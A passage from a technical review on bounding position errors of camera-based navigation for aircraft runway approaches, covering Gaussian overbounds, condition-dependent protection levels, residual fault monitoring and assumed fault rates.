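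The bound controls only the second term. In the runway example, an image contains a gross error with probability 8×10⁻⁴. If the first term is allowed to be 10⁻⁷, the checks can miss at most one gross error in 8,000. To support that figure by the 3/n rule, a designer would need about 24,000 gross errors, and the checks would have to catch them all. Gross errors occur in one of every 1,250 images, so collecting that many would take 30 million independent images, as many as testing the whole system directly. Artificial errors are much easier to produce, but they reveal the checks' miss rate only if they resemble real ones.

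Checks that compare features with each other can also make independent errors dependent. One standard check in the stereo system keeps the largest group of landmarks that agree on a single motion. Whether a landmark is kept depends on the others, so errors that were independent before this selection generally aren't afterwards. The largest group can be the wrong one, too. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* describes a dataset in which 60% of the measurements share a constant offset. Rejecting the minority then removes the correct measurements and makes the result worse.

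For runway corners, the equivalent check is the misfit between the predicted corners and the best camera pose. Bruvik and colleagues explain that pixel errors that exactly match another pose change the estimate without changing the misfit. If any set of corners may fail in any way, the protection level is infinite. They obtain a finite level by assuming that only certain combinations of corners fail. With four corners and an unknown orientation, they can monitor only one faulty corner at a time. Valentin and colleagues write that the check weakens as pixel errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

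Rejecting uncertain predictions doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors Gaussian. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty estimates to existing networks that locate keypoints, and tested them on photographs of people. The errors had heavy tails. For one large network, the share of keypoints inside a predicted region differed from the intended share by an average of 6 percentage points with a Gaussian and 0.2 points with a heavier-tailed *t*-distribution. Removing the most uncertain keypoints, about one in six, eliminated many cases in which the network had confused the left and right legs, but the Gaussian's average difference stayed at 6 points.

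One cause they name is how these networks are trained. The penalty for a misplaced keypoint is one minus e^(−r²/2s²), where r is the error and s is a tolerance that depends on the object. An error of five tolerances already incurs almost the full penalty, so an error of fifty is penalised hardly any more. Valentin and colleagues train their networks with a Gaussian objective, which keeps penalising larger errors more heavily. A runway also has fewer parts to confuse than a crowd of people, so runway keypoint errors may well have lighter tails. But Klushyn and colleagues measured calibration only on objects that the detector had found correctly, and any bound from such data holds only for correctly detected objects.

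### How a usable bound might be attained

There is still a good case that a useful bound is achievable. If pixel-sized errors like those Valentin and colleagues measured are Gaussian, the worst-case method gives a vertical protection level of 7.1 metres. Even if the standard deviation were 40% larger, the level would stay within 10 metres. Ordinary scatter, even when correlated, is therefore not the main obstacle.

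The geometry determines how small gross errors would have to be to keep the height error within a given limit. If no coordinate were ever more than 8 pixels off, the height error would stay within about 10 metres. For a limit of 35 metres, the maximum is 28 pixels. If errors never exceeded that maximum, the designer wouldn't need to know anything else about their distribution.

One way to enforce such a maximum is to predict the corners from another instrument and reject any that the network places too far from the prediction. If the prediction is always within 14 pixels of the truth, and the system rejects corners more than 14 pixels from the prediction, accepted corners are never more than 28 pixels off. But 14 pixels at 2 kilometres correspond to less than 4 metres sideways or in height, so the other instrument must already measure the position much more accurately than the guaranteed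 35 metres. The guarantee therefore comes from that instrument, though the camera may improve the typical accuracy.

Using more keypoints can lower the protection level without another position source. In simulations by Bruvik and colleagues, increasing the number of keypoints from 4 to 30 reduced the along-track protection level at 1 kilometre from over 400 metres to less than 26. With n keypoints, the part due to ordinary noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the part due to an undetected fault shrinks faster, as n^(−3/4). With at least five keypoints, the system can also monitor for two faulty ones at once.

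These gains assume that the noise at each keypoint is independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their average is 0.57σ with 4 keypoints and 0.36σ with 30, compared with 0.18σ for 30 independent keypoints. Adding more keypoints cannot reduce it below about 0.32σ. Similarly, additional runway markings help against gross errors only if the network can get one marking wrong without getting its neighbours wrong in the same way.

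## Can a bound follow each image?

Every bound so far has used one error distribution for all images. But a sharp, sunlit runway one kilometre away is easier to measure than a hazy one at dusk. If a landing system could distinguish easy images from hard ones, it could use a small bound most of the time and a large one only for the hard images.

### How mixing easy and hard images creates a heavy tail

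Suppose a network's pixel errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel in 99% of frames and 5 pixels in the other 1%. These numbers are invented. The variance over all frames is

0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 5² = 1.24,

so the pooled standard deviation is 1.11 pixels. A designer who assumes that the pooled errors are Gaussian would expect them to exceed 5.33 × 1.11 = 5.9 pixels once in ten million frames. In a hard frame, though, 5.9 pixels is only 1.19 standard deviations, and 24% of errors are larger. One frame in a hundred is hard, so errors beyond 5.9 pixels occur about once in 400 frames.

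The heavy tail comes from mixing the two kinds of frame, since neither kind has one by itself. Almost every large error comes from a hard frame.

That makes it easy to find a Gaussian that does bound the mixture. If one frame in ten million may exceed a limit, then one hard frame in 100,000 may exceed it. A Gaussian error exceeds 4.42 standard deviations that often, so the limit is 4.42 × 5 = 22.1 pixels. The bounding Gaussian must reach 22.1 pixels at 5.33 of its own standard deviations, so its standard deviation is 4.1 pixels. This Gaussian also bounds all smaller errors, but not larger ones. Bounding errors of every size would take a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

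A better-shaped bound doesn't help much here, because even the exact mixture gives the same limit of 22.1 pixels for a single error in every frame, easy or hard.

### A bound that holds in every condition

The alternative is to bound the errors separately in each condition. If one bound holds in all of them, it also holds for the mixture, and the proof is short. Let condition *c* occur with probability p_c, and let F_c be the CDF of the error in that condition. The pooled CDF is the average

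F(x) = p₁F₁(x) + p₂F₂(x) + … + pₘFₘ(x).

Suppose F_O is a CDF overbound in every condition. For any x below 0, each F_c(x) is at most F_O(x). F(x) is the average of the F_c(x), weighted by the probabilities p_c, so F(x) ≤ F_O(x) too. For x at or above 0, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed. The result holds whatever the probabilities are, so the designer doesn't have to know how common dusk or haze is.

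The same reasoning applies to a protection level that changes with the condition. If the error exceeds the current level with probability at most R in each condition, it does so with probability at most R overall.

The converse is false. If a bound holds for the mixture with probability R, it follows only that the probability for condition *c* is at most R/p_c. The table shows the difference for the camera in the earlier example, 2 kilometres from the runway. It assumes that all eight pixel coordinates in a frame have the same standard deviation and are otherwise independent.

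| Standard deviation used | Vertical protection level (metres) | Chance of exceeding it in an easy frame | Chance of exceeding it in a hard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 pixels, from the pooled variance | 3.4 | 3×10⁻⁹ | 24% |
| 4.1 pixels, bounding the mixture | 13 | Negligible | 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 pixels, bounding the worst condition | 15 | Negligible | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 or 5 pixels, to match the frame | 3.0 or 15 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

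The bound of 4.1 pixels holds for the mixture, yet in a hard frame the error exceeds it a hundred times too often.

Pooling can also hide an offset. Suppose the network places corners 1 pixel too far right on half of all runways and 1 pixel too far left on the other half, with a Gaussian scatter of 1 pixel. The pooled errors are symmetric about zero and single-peaked, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.65 pixels overbounds them everywhere. But all the errors on one runway share an offset. If 30 of them enter the position with equal weights, their total exceeds the protection level about once in 2,200 images. The pooled bound fails even on average over all runways, because errors that share an offset aren't independent and so DeCleene's theorem doesn't apply. A designer who looked at each runway separately would see the offset and allow for it.

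### Average risk and specific risk

Pullen, Walter and Enge argue in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* that meeting the requirement on average is good enough for most people. They define *average risk* as the probability of an unsafe error, treating everything unknown as random and weighting each possibility by its likelihood. Aviation uses *specific risk*. They found no agreed definition of this term, so they wrote their own, which assumes that every credible event that someone could have known about does happen, and in the most harmful way.

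The two agree about satellite geometry, which the receiver knows, and about thermal noise, which nobody can predict. They disagree about effects between these extremes, such as signal reflections and ionospheric disturbances.

Pullen and colleagues think specific risk is very wasteful. Their main example is an extreme ionospheric disturbance that could cause a 40-metre error in LAAS, the airport-based system. They estimate that the probability of the coincidence needed for such an error is almost certainly below 10⁻¹⁰ per approach, thousands of times smaller than the 2×10⁻⁷ allowed. The ground station must still protect against it, by inflating the values it broadcasts until receivers reject every satellite geometry in which the error could exceed 28 metres. In a simulated day at Newark Airport, the inflation at least doubled one of the broadcast standard deviations most of the time.

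They also looked at WAAS from January 2004 to September 2010. They compared the largest vertical error in each quarter with the protection level at that moment, which was on average 5.4 times larger. They estimate that the record contains between 28 and 140 million independent samples. A bound that errors actually exceeded once in ten million samples would have failed about 3 to 14 times in that record. They conclude that protection levels could be two to five times lower for users who accept average risk.

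Their last objection is that safety may suffer if engineers spend their time on a few peculiar worst cases and neglect others, such as several identical receivers failing together.

Pullen and colleagues trace aviation's stricter rule to an earlier era, when flying was more dangerous and regulators set deterministic guidelines, and they credit the rule with part of the improvement since. The runway example suggests another reason to keep it. If the hard frames are the ones with a low sun behind the runway, the crew knows before the approach that it will get them. With the bound of 4.1 pixels, the relevant probability for that crew is 10⁻⁵, however safe midday landings are. The average risk also depends on the airline. One that made a tenth of its approaches into a low sun, instead of a hundredth, would have ten times the average risk with the same equipment.

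For the camera, the choice between the average-risk and specific-risk rules matters less than whether the system can detect a hard frame. If it can't, the vertical protection level is 13 metres under average risk and 15 metres under specific risk. Both exceed the alert limit of 10 metres, so neither rule would ever permit an approach. If the system can detect hard frames, the level is 3 metres in 99% of frames.

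### Sorting by range, light and weather

Satellite navigation engineers sort errors by the satellite's elevation, which the receiver can calculate. A camera system could sort them by distance to the runway, light and weather. It should get these from sources other than the image, such as a rough position from another instrument, the time and heading (which give the sun's direction) and the airport's weather report. Otherwise, a misleading image could also cause the system to choose the wrong group.

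Five ranges of distance, four kinds of light and four kinds of weather make 80 *bins*. Daedalean's projected million images would contain about 50,000 independent samples, or 625 per bin if they were spread evenly. By the 3/n rule, 625 samples can show only that an error exceeds some limit less than 0.5% of the time. Supporting a probability of 10⁻⁷ in every bin would take 2.4 billion independent samples, 80 times as many as supporting it for all the images together. Ordinary flights also wouldn't fill the bins evenly, and a bin that contains one frame in 10,000 would get five samples.

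The bound seems to need much less inflation if the designer assumes that errors within a bin are Gaussian, because then only the standard deviation is uncertain. With 625 samples in a bin and 90% confidence, the standard deviation must be inflated by 4%, or by 9% to have that confidence in all 80 bins at once. By comparison, the bound in the pooled example had to be 3.7 times the measured standard deviation. But no bin would contain nearly enough data to check the Gaussian tail, and a bin can itself contain a mixture. For example, "dusk" may include both runways with bright edge lights and runways without them.

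Simulation can supply images for the rare bins. *PASS* (2026) describes a simulator for precision approaches that varies the light, the weather, the look of the runway and objects in front of it while keeping the flight path and camera geometry fixed, so a change in the errors must come from the condition that changed. This is a good way to find which conditions matter and where to draw the boundaries between bins. Simulation is weaker evidence about the size of the errors, because Bougacha and colleagues found that switching to another source of rendered images could make a runway detector much worse.

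The designer also has to test each bin on data not used to set its bound. *Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* (2026), a benchmark for locating aircraft from the air, keeps all related observations of one query on the same side of the split between these two sets of data. For runways, that would mean keeping all images of a runway together. The benchmark also examines errors by group and checks the predicted uncertainties separately, because two methods with the same overall position error can differ in both respects.

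### Dividing by the predicted uncertainty

The network's own predicted uncertainty promises a much finer sorting, with no bins at all. Let ε be the error in one pixel coordinate and s the standard deviation that the network predicted for it. The *normalised error* is

z = ε / s.

An error of 10 pixels in a frame with s = 5 and an error of 2 pixels in a frame with s = 1 both give z = 2. If the predictions are right, the normalised errors follow a standard Gaussian in both easy and hard frames, so the designer can pool them without creating a heavy tail. If the normalised errors are spread somewhat more widely, the designer finds a Gaussian overbound for z with a standard deviation of k, and the system uses k × s as the standard deviation of the bound for each coordinate.

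Bruvik and colleagues perform this division at the start of their algorithm and in effect set k to 1. The 20% increase that Valentin and colleagues suggest would make k 1.2. Zouzou and colleagues apply a related idea to the box around the runway. They divide the error at each edge by the predicted box's width or height, so the safety margin grows with the apparent size of the runway.

For k × s to be a valid bound, the overbound on z has to hold in every foreseeable condition and for every value of s. An overbound on the pooled values of z isn't enough, because they are a mixture too. Suppose the network in the first example recognises nine out of ten hard frames and predicts 5 pixels for them. In the tenth, it predicts 1 pixel although the true standard deviation is 5. The pooled standard deviation of z is then 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1, but z exceeds 5.33 about once in 3,500 frames.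 To reduce that to once in ten million, the network would have to miss no more than one hard frame in 29,000.

The usual tests would miss this. One common test, described by Yan and colleagues, is the *normalised estimation error squared*, which compares actual errors with the reported variance. For a single coordinate it is z², which should average 1. In the example it averages 1.024, but over a thousand independent frames, chance alone typically moves the average by 0.045. Yan and colleagues also warn that an interval with well-supported coverage is not automatically a protection level. The example shows why, since an interval meant to contain 95% of the errors would contain 94.9%.

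A second requirement, which satellite navigation mostly avoids, arises because the theorems treat the weights in the position calculation as fixed numbers. In a camera system, the weights depend on the predicted uncertainties, which come from the same image as the errors. The bound on each error must therefore hold given all the uncertainties predicted for that image, and the errors must also be independent given those uncertainties.

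This also makes overconfidence more harmful. Suppose a system averages four measurements of the same quantity, three with a true standard deviation of 1 and a fourth with a true standard deviation of 5. If the network predicts 1 for all four, they get equal weights, and the error of the average exceeds the protection level 4% of the time. If the network instead predicts 0.5 for the fourth, that measurement gets four times the weight of each of the others. The protection level shrinks and the error grows, so the error exceeds the protection level nearly half the time.

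### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images

A network learns to predict large uncertainties because training penalises it for large errors with small predicted uncertainties, but this penalty applies only to the training images. For a kind of runway absent from those images, the predicted uncertainty is as much an extrapolation as the predicted corner, and both depend on the same internal features. If the network mistakes a taxiway edge for the runway edge, its training won't necessarily make it predict a large uncertainty.

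Inflation is a poor remedy. Covering a 20-pixel mistake that the network made with s = 1 would require k to be about 3.8. The system has no way to identify which images need the larger bound, so it would have to make every bound 3.8 times larger, which would remove most of the benefit of following the image.

*Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* points out that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input without making assumptions about the errors. Each image occurs once and gives only one error per coordinate, which is almost no information about a distribution. Any bound for that image therefore has to use data from other images and assume that they are similar in the ways that matter. The conformal margins of Zouzou and colleagues need a weaker assumption, that new images are *exchangeable* with the calibration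 images, meaning that their order carries no information. But the guarantee then holds only on average over images, so a margin that covers 70% of all runways could cover a much smaller share at dusk.

The same work proposes training a network to output an overbound instead of its best estimate of the standard deviation. The network's inputs describe the conditions of a satellite measurement. During training, the method estimates many quantiles of the error under those conditions and looks for a narrow Gaussian pair that satisfies the paired inequalities at each quantile, with an excess mass of 0.25%. It trains five copies of the network and uses the most pessimistic result on each side. For errors from reflections and the atmosphere, it produced tighter bounds than the classical methods.

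This is the right objective, because it trains the network to be conservative rather than accurate on average. But training checks this only at certain quantiles. The simulations use 100 evenly spaced quantiles, so the outermost are at about 1% and 99%. The integrity risk in the tests is 10⁻³, which is already beyond that range, and a bound for a risk of 10⁻⁷ would depend almost entirely on the assumed Gaussian shape. The tests also have not included images.

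### A protection level from each camera image

In *Data-driven protection levels for camera and 3D map-based safe urban localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) went further than most by computing a protection level for every image and testing it on real photographs. Their method locates a car using a camera and a three-dimensional laser map of the streets.

The car starts with a rough position. Software renders the map as it should look from there. A neural network then compares this view with the camera image and estimates how far off the rough position is. A second network predicts the uncertainty of that estimate, including how errors in different directions are related.

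As well as using this predicted uncertainty, Gupta and Gao ran the networks from 24 random positions within a metre of the rough one in each direction, with the camera turned by up to 5 degrees. Each position's offset from the rough one is known, so the software can convert the 24 results into 24 estimates of the same error. These estimates agree if the networks work well, but scatter if the networks handle the image poorly or the street is full of identical windows.

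Each estimate becomes one Gaussian in a mixture, with its own predicted standard deviation. Estimates far from the median get less weight; for example, one that is five times the typical deviation away counts about 3% as much as one at the median. The protection level is the distance beyond which the mixture's remaining probability equals the allowed risk, calculated separately for the sideways, forward and vertical directions.

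The data came from KITTI, a public collection of drives around Karlsruhe, Germany. Gupta and Gao trained the networks on 11,455 images and tested them on 4,441 from a separate drive. They set the integrity risk to 0.01, so the error should exceed the protection level in at most one image in a hundred.

| Method | Failure rate sideways | Failure rate forward | Failure rate vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
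| Predicted uncertainty alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Full mixture | 0.01 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

So the predicted uncertainty alone was too small, and adding the scatter of the 24 estimates made it large enough. If the errors were Gaussian, a failure rate of 5% instead of 1% would mean the true standard deviation was 31% larger than predicted. Errors beyond 5.33 predicted standard deviations would then be 500 times as frequent as intended.

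The protection levels were also reasonably tight, averaging less than a metre above the actual error when the system was available. But they often exceeded the alert limit when the error did not. Gupta and Gao's measure of these false alarms, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 for sideways error and 0.40 for forward error.

The allowed risk of 0.01 is 50,000 times the 2×10⁻⁷ allowed for a satellite approach. When Gupta and Gao tried to reduce it, either the failure rate didn't fall to match or the protection levels and false alarms grew considerably. They suspect that their mixture doesn't represent the uncertainty accurately at smaller risks. That is plausible, because the mixture is a prediction of the error distribution and nothing makes it pessimistic. All 24 estimates also come from the same photograph, map and network, so if the map is shifted by a metre, they can all have the same error.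 The test drive couldn't have confirmed a much smaller risk, since even 4,441 independent images without a failure would only show that the rate is below 7×10⁻⁴.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) combines cameras with acoustic sensing along a fibre to follow vehicles through road tunnels. It suggests calling such figures candidate conservative bounds until tests have established their coverage, how often they wrongly indicate safety, and how quickly a warning comes.

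The closest successor for runways is the algorithm of Bruvik and colleagues. It treats any departure from the predicted Gaussians as a fault, so the risk allowed for faults has to cover confident mistakes on unfamiliar runways. Before dividing the total risk of 10⁻⁵ between noise and single faults, the algorithm subtracts the probability that two or more corners fail together. If the four corners fail independently at the assumed rate of 10⁻⁴, that probability is only about 6×10⁻⁸. But if one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar in a way that misplaces several corners, the probability rises to 10⁻⁴. This exceeds the total risk, so no finite protection level would exist.

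## What happens to the integrity argument when no usable bound exists?

A designer without a usable bound can still put a standard deviation into the protection-level formula. In the earlier example, the runway camera is 2 kilometres out, with Gaussian pixel errors of 1 pixel and one coordinate in 10,000 grossly wrong. If the designer ignores the gross errors, the protection level in height is 3 metres. That is well below an alert limit of 10 metres, so the system reports that the approach can continue. But in about one image in 4,000, the computed height is wrong by more than 10 metres. The protection level for those images is still 3 metres, because it depends only on the predicted uncertainties and the geometry.

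If the designer includes the gross errors, DeCleene's Gaussian overbound gives a protection level of 63 metres. This exceeds the loosest alert limit, 35 metres, so the system is unavailable on every approach. That is safe, but it defeats the camera's purpose, which is to take over when satellite signals fail. The crew still has to break off the approach, as it would without the camera.

### Treating gross errors as faults

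The main way out is to remove gross errors from the nominal distribution and call them faults. The probability of hazardously misleading information is then at most the sum of three terms:

- P(no fault) × P(error exceeds the protection level, given no fault);
- for each fault that the system monitors, P(fault) × P(error exceeds the protection level and the monitor misses the fault, given the fault);
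- P(a fault that the system doesn't monitor).

Core-tail overbounding also separates rare errors from the rest, but it has to treat each rare error as infinite, so their total probability must stay below the integrity risk. If a monitor detects nearly all the harmful faults, the probability of a fault can be thousands of times higher than the integrity risk.

Satellite receivers monitor for faults by checking the satellites against each other. Valentin and colleagues adapted one such check to runway corners in 2025, and Bruvik and colleagues derived protection levels from it in August 2026.

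### The residual test

The four runway corners give eight pixel coordinates, while the pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. So the fit generally can't match all eight coordinates exactly, and two independent combinations of them remain as a check. The system uses the fitted pose to project the corners back into the image, subtracts the positions the network predicted, and divides each difference by its predicted standard deviation. The *residual* r is the square root of the sum of the squares of these eight numbers.

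If the pixel errors really follow the predicted Gaussians, r² follows a *chi-squared distribution* with two degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of two independent standard Gaussian variables. In that case

P(r > τ) = e^(−τ²/2).

Bruvik and colleagues allow a false alarm once in 100,000 images, which puts the threshold τ at 4.80. The system rejects the image if r is larger. (The algorithm that Valentin and colleagues printed has the comparison the other way round and would reject the good fits, presumably by mistake.)

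When one corner is badly misplaced, the fit partly follows it by changing the pose, and only the remaining mismatch enters the residual. Bruvik and colleagues therefore work through a list of *fault hypotheses*, each of which names the corners that are wrong. A faulty corner may be off by any distance in any direction, but the other corners must be enough to determine the pose. Each corner supplies two coordinates, so with n corners, s of them faulty, and m unknowns, the condition is

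2(n − s) ≥ m.

With four corners and six unknowns, s can be at most 1.

### The worst fault that the test can miss

Bruvik and colleagues subtract the small chance of a double fault from their total risk of 10⁻⁵ and give half of the rest to ordinary noise, which makes the K-factor 4.57. The other half, about 5×10⁻⁶, goes to single faults. They assume a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per corner, so single faults occur in four images out of 10,000, and the test can miss no more than about 1.2% of them.

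Let λ be the residual that a fault would leave without noise. With noise, the residual from a fault with λ = 6.95 stays below the threshold of 4.80 in 1.2% of images, and the test misses the fault in those images. It misses larger faults less often.

How much harm can such a fault do? Bruvik and colleagues divide the position error that a fault causes by the residual λ that it leaves, and call the ratio the *slope*, g. A steep slope means that the position moves a long way while the residual hardly changes. Since nobody knows in which direction a corner will fail, they use the direction with the steepest slope, for which a formula exists. The protection level is

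g × λ + K × σ,

where g is the steepest slope under any of the hypotheses, λ is the value just calculated, and σ is the standard deviation of the position error due to noise.

This sum covers faults of every size. If a fault leaves a residual larger than λ, the test misses it rarely enough. If the residual is smaller, the fault moves the position by less than g × λ, so the error can exceed the sum only if the noise adds more than K × σ, which is also rare enough.

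### Four corners at 2 kilometres

Bruvik and colleagues applied this to their simulated runway. At 2 kilometres, with the orientation unknown, the protection level was more than 700 metres along the track and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and vertically. The levels reported earlier were far lower because other instruments supplied the orientation.

The geometry explains most of the difference. The near end of the runway is 184 pixels wide in the image and the far end is 74. Suppose the network places one near corner 62 pixels too far in, which makes the near end look a third narrower. The fit responds by moving the camera about 660 metres back. From there the far end should look about 10 pixels narrower too, and it doesn't. That is almost the only mismatch, because changes in height and pitch can explain the vertical positions of the corners. It gives λ = 6.95, so the test misses this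 fault 1.2% of the time. (An error of 660 metres in 2 kilometres is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate, so these along-track figures are rough.)

If the orientation is known, the pitch can't change to absorb the fault, so the worst fault with the same chance of escaping the test is only about 14 pixels. The table splits the resulting protection levels into their two parts, using the weights from the earlier camera example.

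| Direction | Noise, K × σ (metres) | Undetected fault, g × λ (metres) | Protection level (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Height | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Along the track | 51 | 87 | 138 |

These protection levels are calculated as if the supplied orientation were exact. A pitch error of 0.05 degrees shifts all four corners vertically by about 6 pixels and changes the computed height by about 4 metres. The residual test would miss this error roughly nine times in ten. A real system would therefore also need to bound the orientation error and add its effect to the protection level.

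Extra keypoints reduce both parts, and the fault part shrinks faster, as n^(−3/4). A single keypoint's influence on the fit shrinks roughly as 1/n. Extra keypoints also add noise to the residual, which makes a fault harder to detect, but this raises λ only as n^(1/4).

### How much the Gaussian still matters

The noise model is still a Gaussian with the network's predicted standard deviations, but the method depends less on its far tail than K × σ alone does. In the table, the height protection level of 6.4 metres is more than 11 standard deviations of the height noise, because it includes an allowance for an undetected fault even when no fault has occurred. If the true standard deviations were 20% larger than predicted, the level would still be more than 9 standard deviations.

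Such overconfidence would first cause false alarms. With two degrees of freedom, the residual would exceed the threshold about 34 times as often as intended, and the system would reject many good images.

The designer also doesn't need to know how large the gross errors are or how they are distributed. Any departure from the Gaussian in a single corner counts as a fault, whether it is 5 pixels or 500. This improves on the overbounds, which needed a shift or a standard deviation large enough to cover the gross errors.

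In exchange, the designer must know how often corners fail and how many fail at once, and Bruvik and colleagues had to assume both.

### When two corners fail together

If each of four corners fails independently with probability p, two or more fail together with a probability of about 6p². When the system monitors only single faults, this probability comes straight out of the risk budget. At the satellite requirement of 2×10⁻⁷, double faults use up the whole budget when

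6p² = 2×10⁻⁷, or p ≈ 1.8×10⁻⁴.

The assumed rate of 10⁻⁴ is just over half of that and already uses 30% of the budget. At twice the assumed rate, no finite protection level exists.

Even this treats an approach as a single draw. ICAO's experts do the same for satellites because satellite errors change slowly. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors of Daedalean's network changed within about three seconds, so a 150-second approach would contain about fifty draws. If each draw may use only a fiftieth of the budget, p must be below 2.6×10⁻⁵.

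Extra keypoints make unmonitored double faults more likely because more pairs can fail. With 30 keypoints and p = 10⁻⁴, the probability that two or more fail together is 4.3×10⁻⁶, more than twenty times the satellite requirement. The system then has to monitor pairs as well, which it can do. The probability that three or more keypoints fail together is only about 4×10⁻⁹ if failures are independent.

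Errors in the two far corners probably aren't independent, since a mistake like the 184-metre error misplaces both. If such a mistake happens in one image in 10,000, the probability of a double fault is 500 times the satellite requirement.

Supplying the orientation also helps here, because it cuts the unknowns from six to three, and the condition 2(n − s) ≥ m then allows two faulty corners out of four. Bruvik and colleagues don't report this case, but their formula covers it. At a risk of 2×10⁻⁷, monitoring only single faults gives a height protection level of 7.5 metres. Monitoring pairs of faults as well raises it to about 20 metres, or about 21 if each pair fails as often as a single corner. The hardest case is a fault in both near corners, because it leaves only the far corners to check them against.

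Without assuming that pairs of corners fail independently, a designer can still meet a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, but not one of 10 metres. The along-track protection level is close to 900 metres, so another instrument would have to measure that distance.

### Errors that fit another pose

No such repair exists when three or four corners are faulty. From a point 10 metres higher, the near corners appear 37 pixels lower in the image and the far corners 15 pixels lower. If the network misplaces the corners by these amounts, the height is wrong by 10 metres, but the residual is zero and the protection level is the same as for a correct image.

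Random errors are very unlikely to combine to match another pose so closely, but a systematic cause, such as a parallel runway or wrong database coordinates for the whole runway, can produce such a match. Thirty keypoints on the same runway would then fit together just as well as four. Only a position source that doesn't depend on the image or the database can reveal such an error.

Without a usable bound, the probability of a consistent fault goes directly into the third term of the risk sum. Under the 3/n rule, supporting a probability of 2×10⁻⁷ per approach from data alone would require about 15 million independent approaches without a consistent fault.

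### A camera in reserve

Thys and colleagues, from the French avionics company Safran and the civil aviation university ENAC, compute two aircraft positions in parallel so that the camera and the satellites don't have to share a risk budget. One position comes from satellites, inertial sensors and a barometric altimeter, and the other replaces the satellites with the camera. The crew gets guidance from the satellite-based position until the satellite service is declared lost, and from the camera-based position afterwards. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* had earlier proposed using a camera to continue an approach after the satellite service or the airport's radio landing beam fails.

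Keeping the satellite solution separate from the camera protects it. In a combined solution, camera faults would use up part of the allowed integrity risk, so the satellite signals would have to meet a stricter requirement.

It doesn't make the requirement on the camera any easier to meet. Thys and colleagues can't know in advance which solution an approach will use, so they give each the full 2×10⁻⁷. For the camera solution, they assign 4×10⁻⁸ to noise and print 1.6×10⁻⁸ for faults. These add up to 5.6×10⁻⁸, not 2×10⁻⁷. The exponent in the fault figure is probably a misprint, since 1.6×10⁻⁷ would make the sum exact. The article draws on a conference paper, *Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System*, but Safran's short summary of that paper contains no figures that would settle the question.

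The difference changes how many faults the monitor may miss. Thys and colleagues assume that a vision fault affects 1.6×10⁻⁴ of approaches. At that rate, the monitor may miss one fault in 1,000 with a fault share of 1.6×10⁻⁷, but only one in 10,000 with the printed share.

Little evidence supports the assumed fault rate. Thys and colleagues take a figure of 10⁻⁴ from earlier work, raise it slightly to be cautious, and say that the true rate is hard to establish without the decades of experience that exist for satellites. By the 3/n rule, supporting a rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴ would take about 19,000 approaches without a fault. *PASS* simulates complete approaches with matching camera and inertial data, which is the right form of data for such a count, but the result would apply to real approaches only if faults were as common in the simulator as in flight.

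The rate that Thys and colleagues assume also applies to a whole approach, while Bruvik and colleagues assume a rate for each corner in each image. If an approach contains fifty independent draws and each of four corners fails in one draw out of 10,000, about one approach in fifty includes a fault. That is more than a hundred times Thys and colleagues' rate. Their rate can be right only if faults are much rarer per image than Bruvik and colleagues suppose, or if one fault typically lasts for most of the approach.

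The noise share brings back the original problem. Thys and colleagues count glare, motion blur and reflections from the runway as noise, and rely on an assumed Gaussian to keep the probability of extreme cases below 4×10⁻⁸. But Zhu and colleagues found that overexposure and blur can shift several corners the same way. Under the article's own definitions, such a shift is a bias and should be counted as a fault.

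A reserve system can tolerate more false alarms, because a false alarm matters only if the satellites are also out. Thys and colleagues let the camera's monitor raise one in 3% of approaches. With one test per second over the last 15 seconds, that works out to 2×10⁻³ per test, compared with the 10⁻⁵ that Bruvik and colleagues allow. Allowing more false alarms lowers the monitor's threshold, so it catches smaller faults, but the gain is modest. In the example with single faults and a risk of 2×10⁻⁷, the height protection level falls from 7.5 to 6.9 metres.

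A designer might also want credit for how rarely the camera is used, but that would mean averaging risk over all approaches, which aviation doesn't accept. Thys and colleagues allow the satellite signals to fail in one approach in 1,000. If failures were that frequent and unrelated to vision faults, the probability of a lost signal and a vision fault in the same approach would be 1.6×10⁻⁷. That is below the required 2×10⁻⁷, so on average the camera's faults would meet the requirement without a monitor. But interference is concentrated in certain places, and a crew approaching an airport near a jammer would depend on the camera every time, with a risk of 1.6×10⁻⁴.

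For air-taxi landing systems, *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) likewise uses the camera only if its own integrity risk meets the requirement. It reports that no standard method exists for assessing that risk, and *Integrity of Visual Navigation* also found no agreed framework for cameras.

### Covering every plausible match

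Some gross errors come from matching an image feature to the wrong object on the ground. A designer can avoid estimating how often this happens if the system doesn't have to choose between possible matches. A patent application, *Vision-Based Navigation System Incorporating High-Confidence Error Overbounding of Multiple Optical Poses* (2023), describes how to do this.

Its example uses the rows of lights that lead up to a runway. A camera image shows three rows, which could be the first, second and third rows or the second, third and fourth. The two views look almost identical, although the camera positions are more than 60 metres apart. The system computes a pose for each possible match. It compares each pose with other evidence, such as an altimeter reading or an earlier position carried forward by inertial sensors, and discards any pose that is too improbable. For each remaining pose,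 it calculates an error bound that holds if its match is correct. The final bound encloses all of these bounds.

If two candidate positions are 60 metres apart along the track and each has a bound of 20 metres, the combined interval is 100 metres long. Guidance from its midpoint has a protection level of 50 metres. This calculation doesn't depend on which match is more likely, but reliable probabilities for the matches can give a tighter bound.

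Instead of a fault rate, this argument requires the correct match to be on the list and to stay there. The probability that the true error exceeds the final bound is at most

P(the correct match is missing or discarded) + P(the error exceeds the bound for the correct match).

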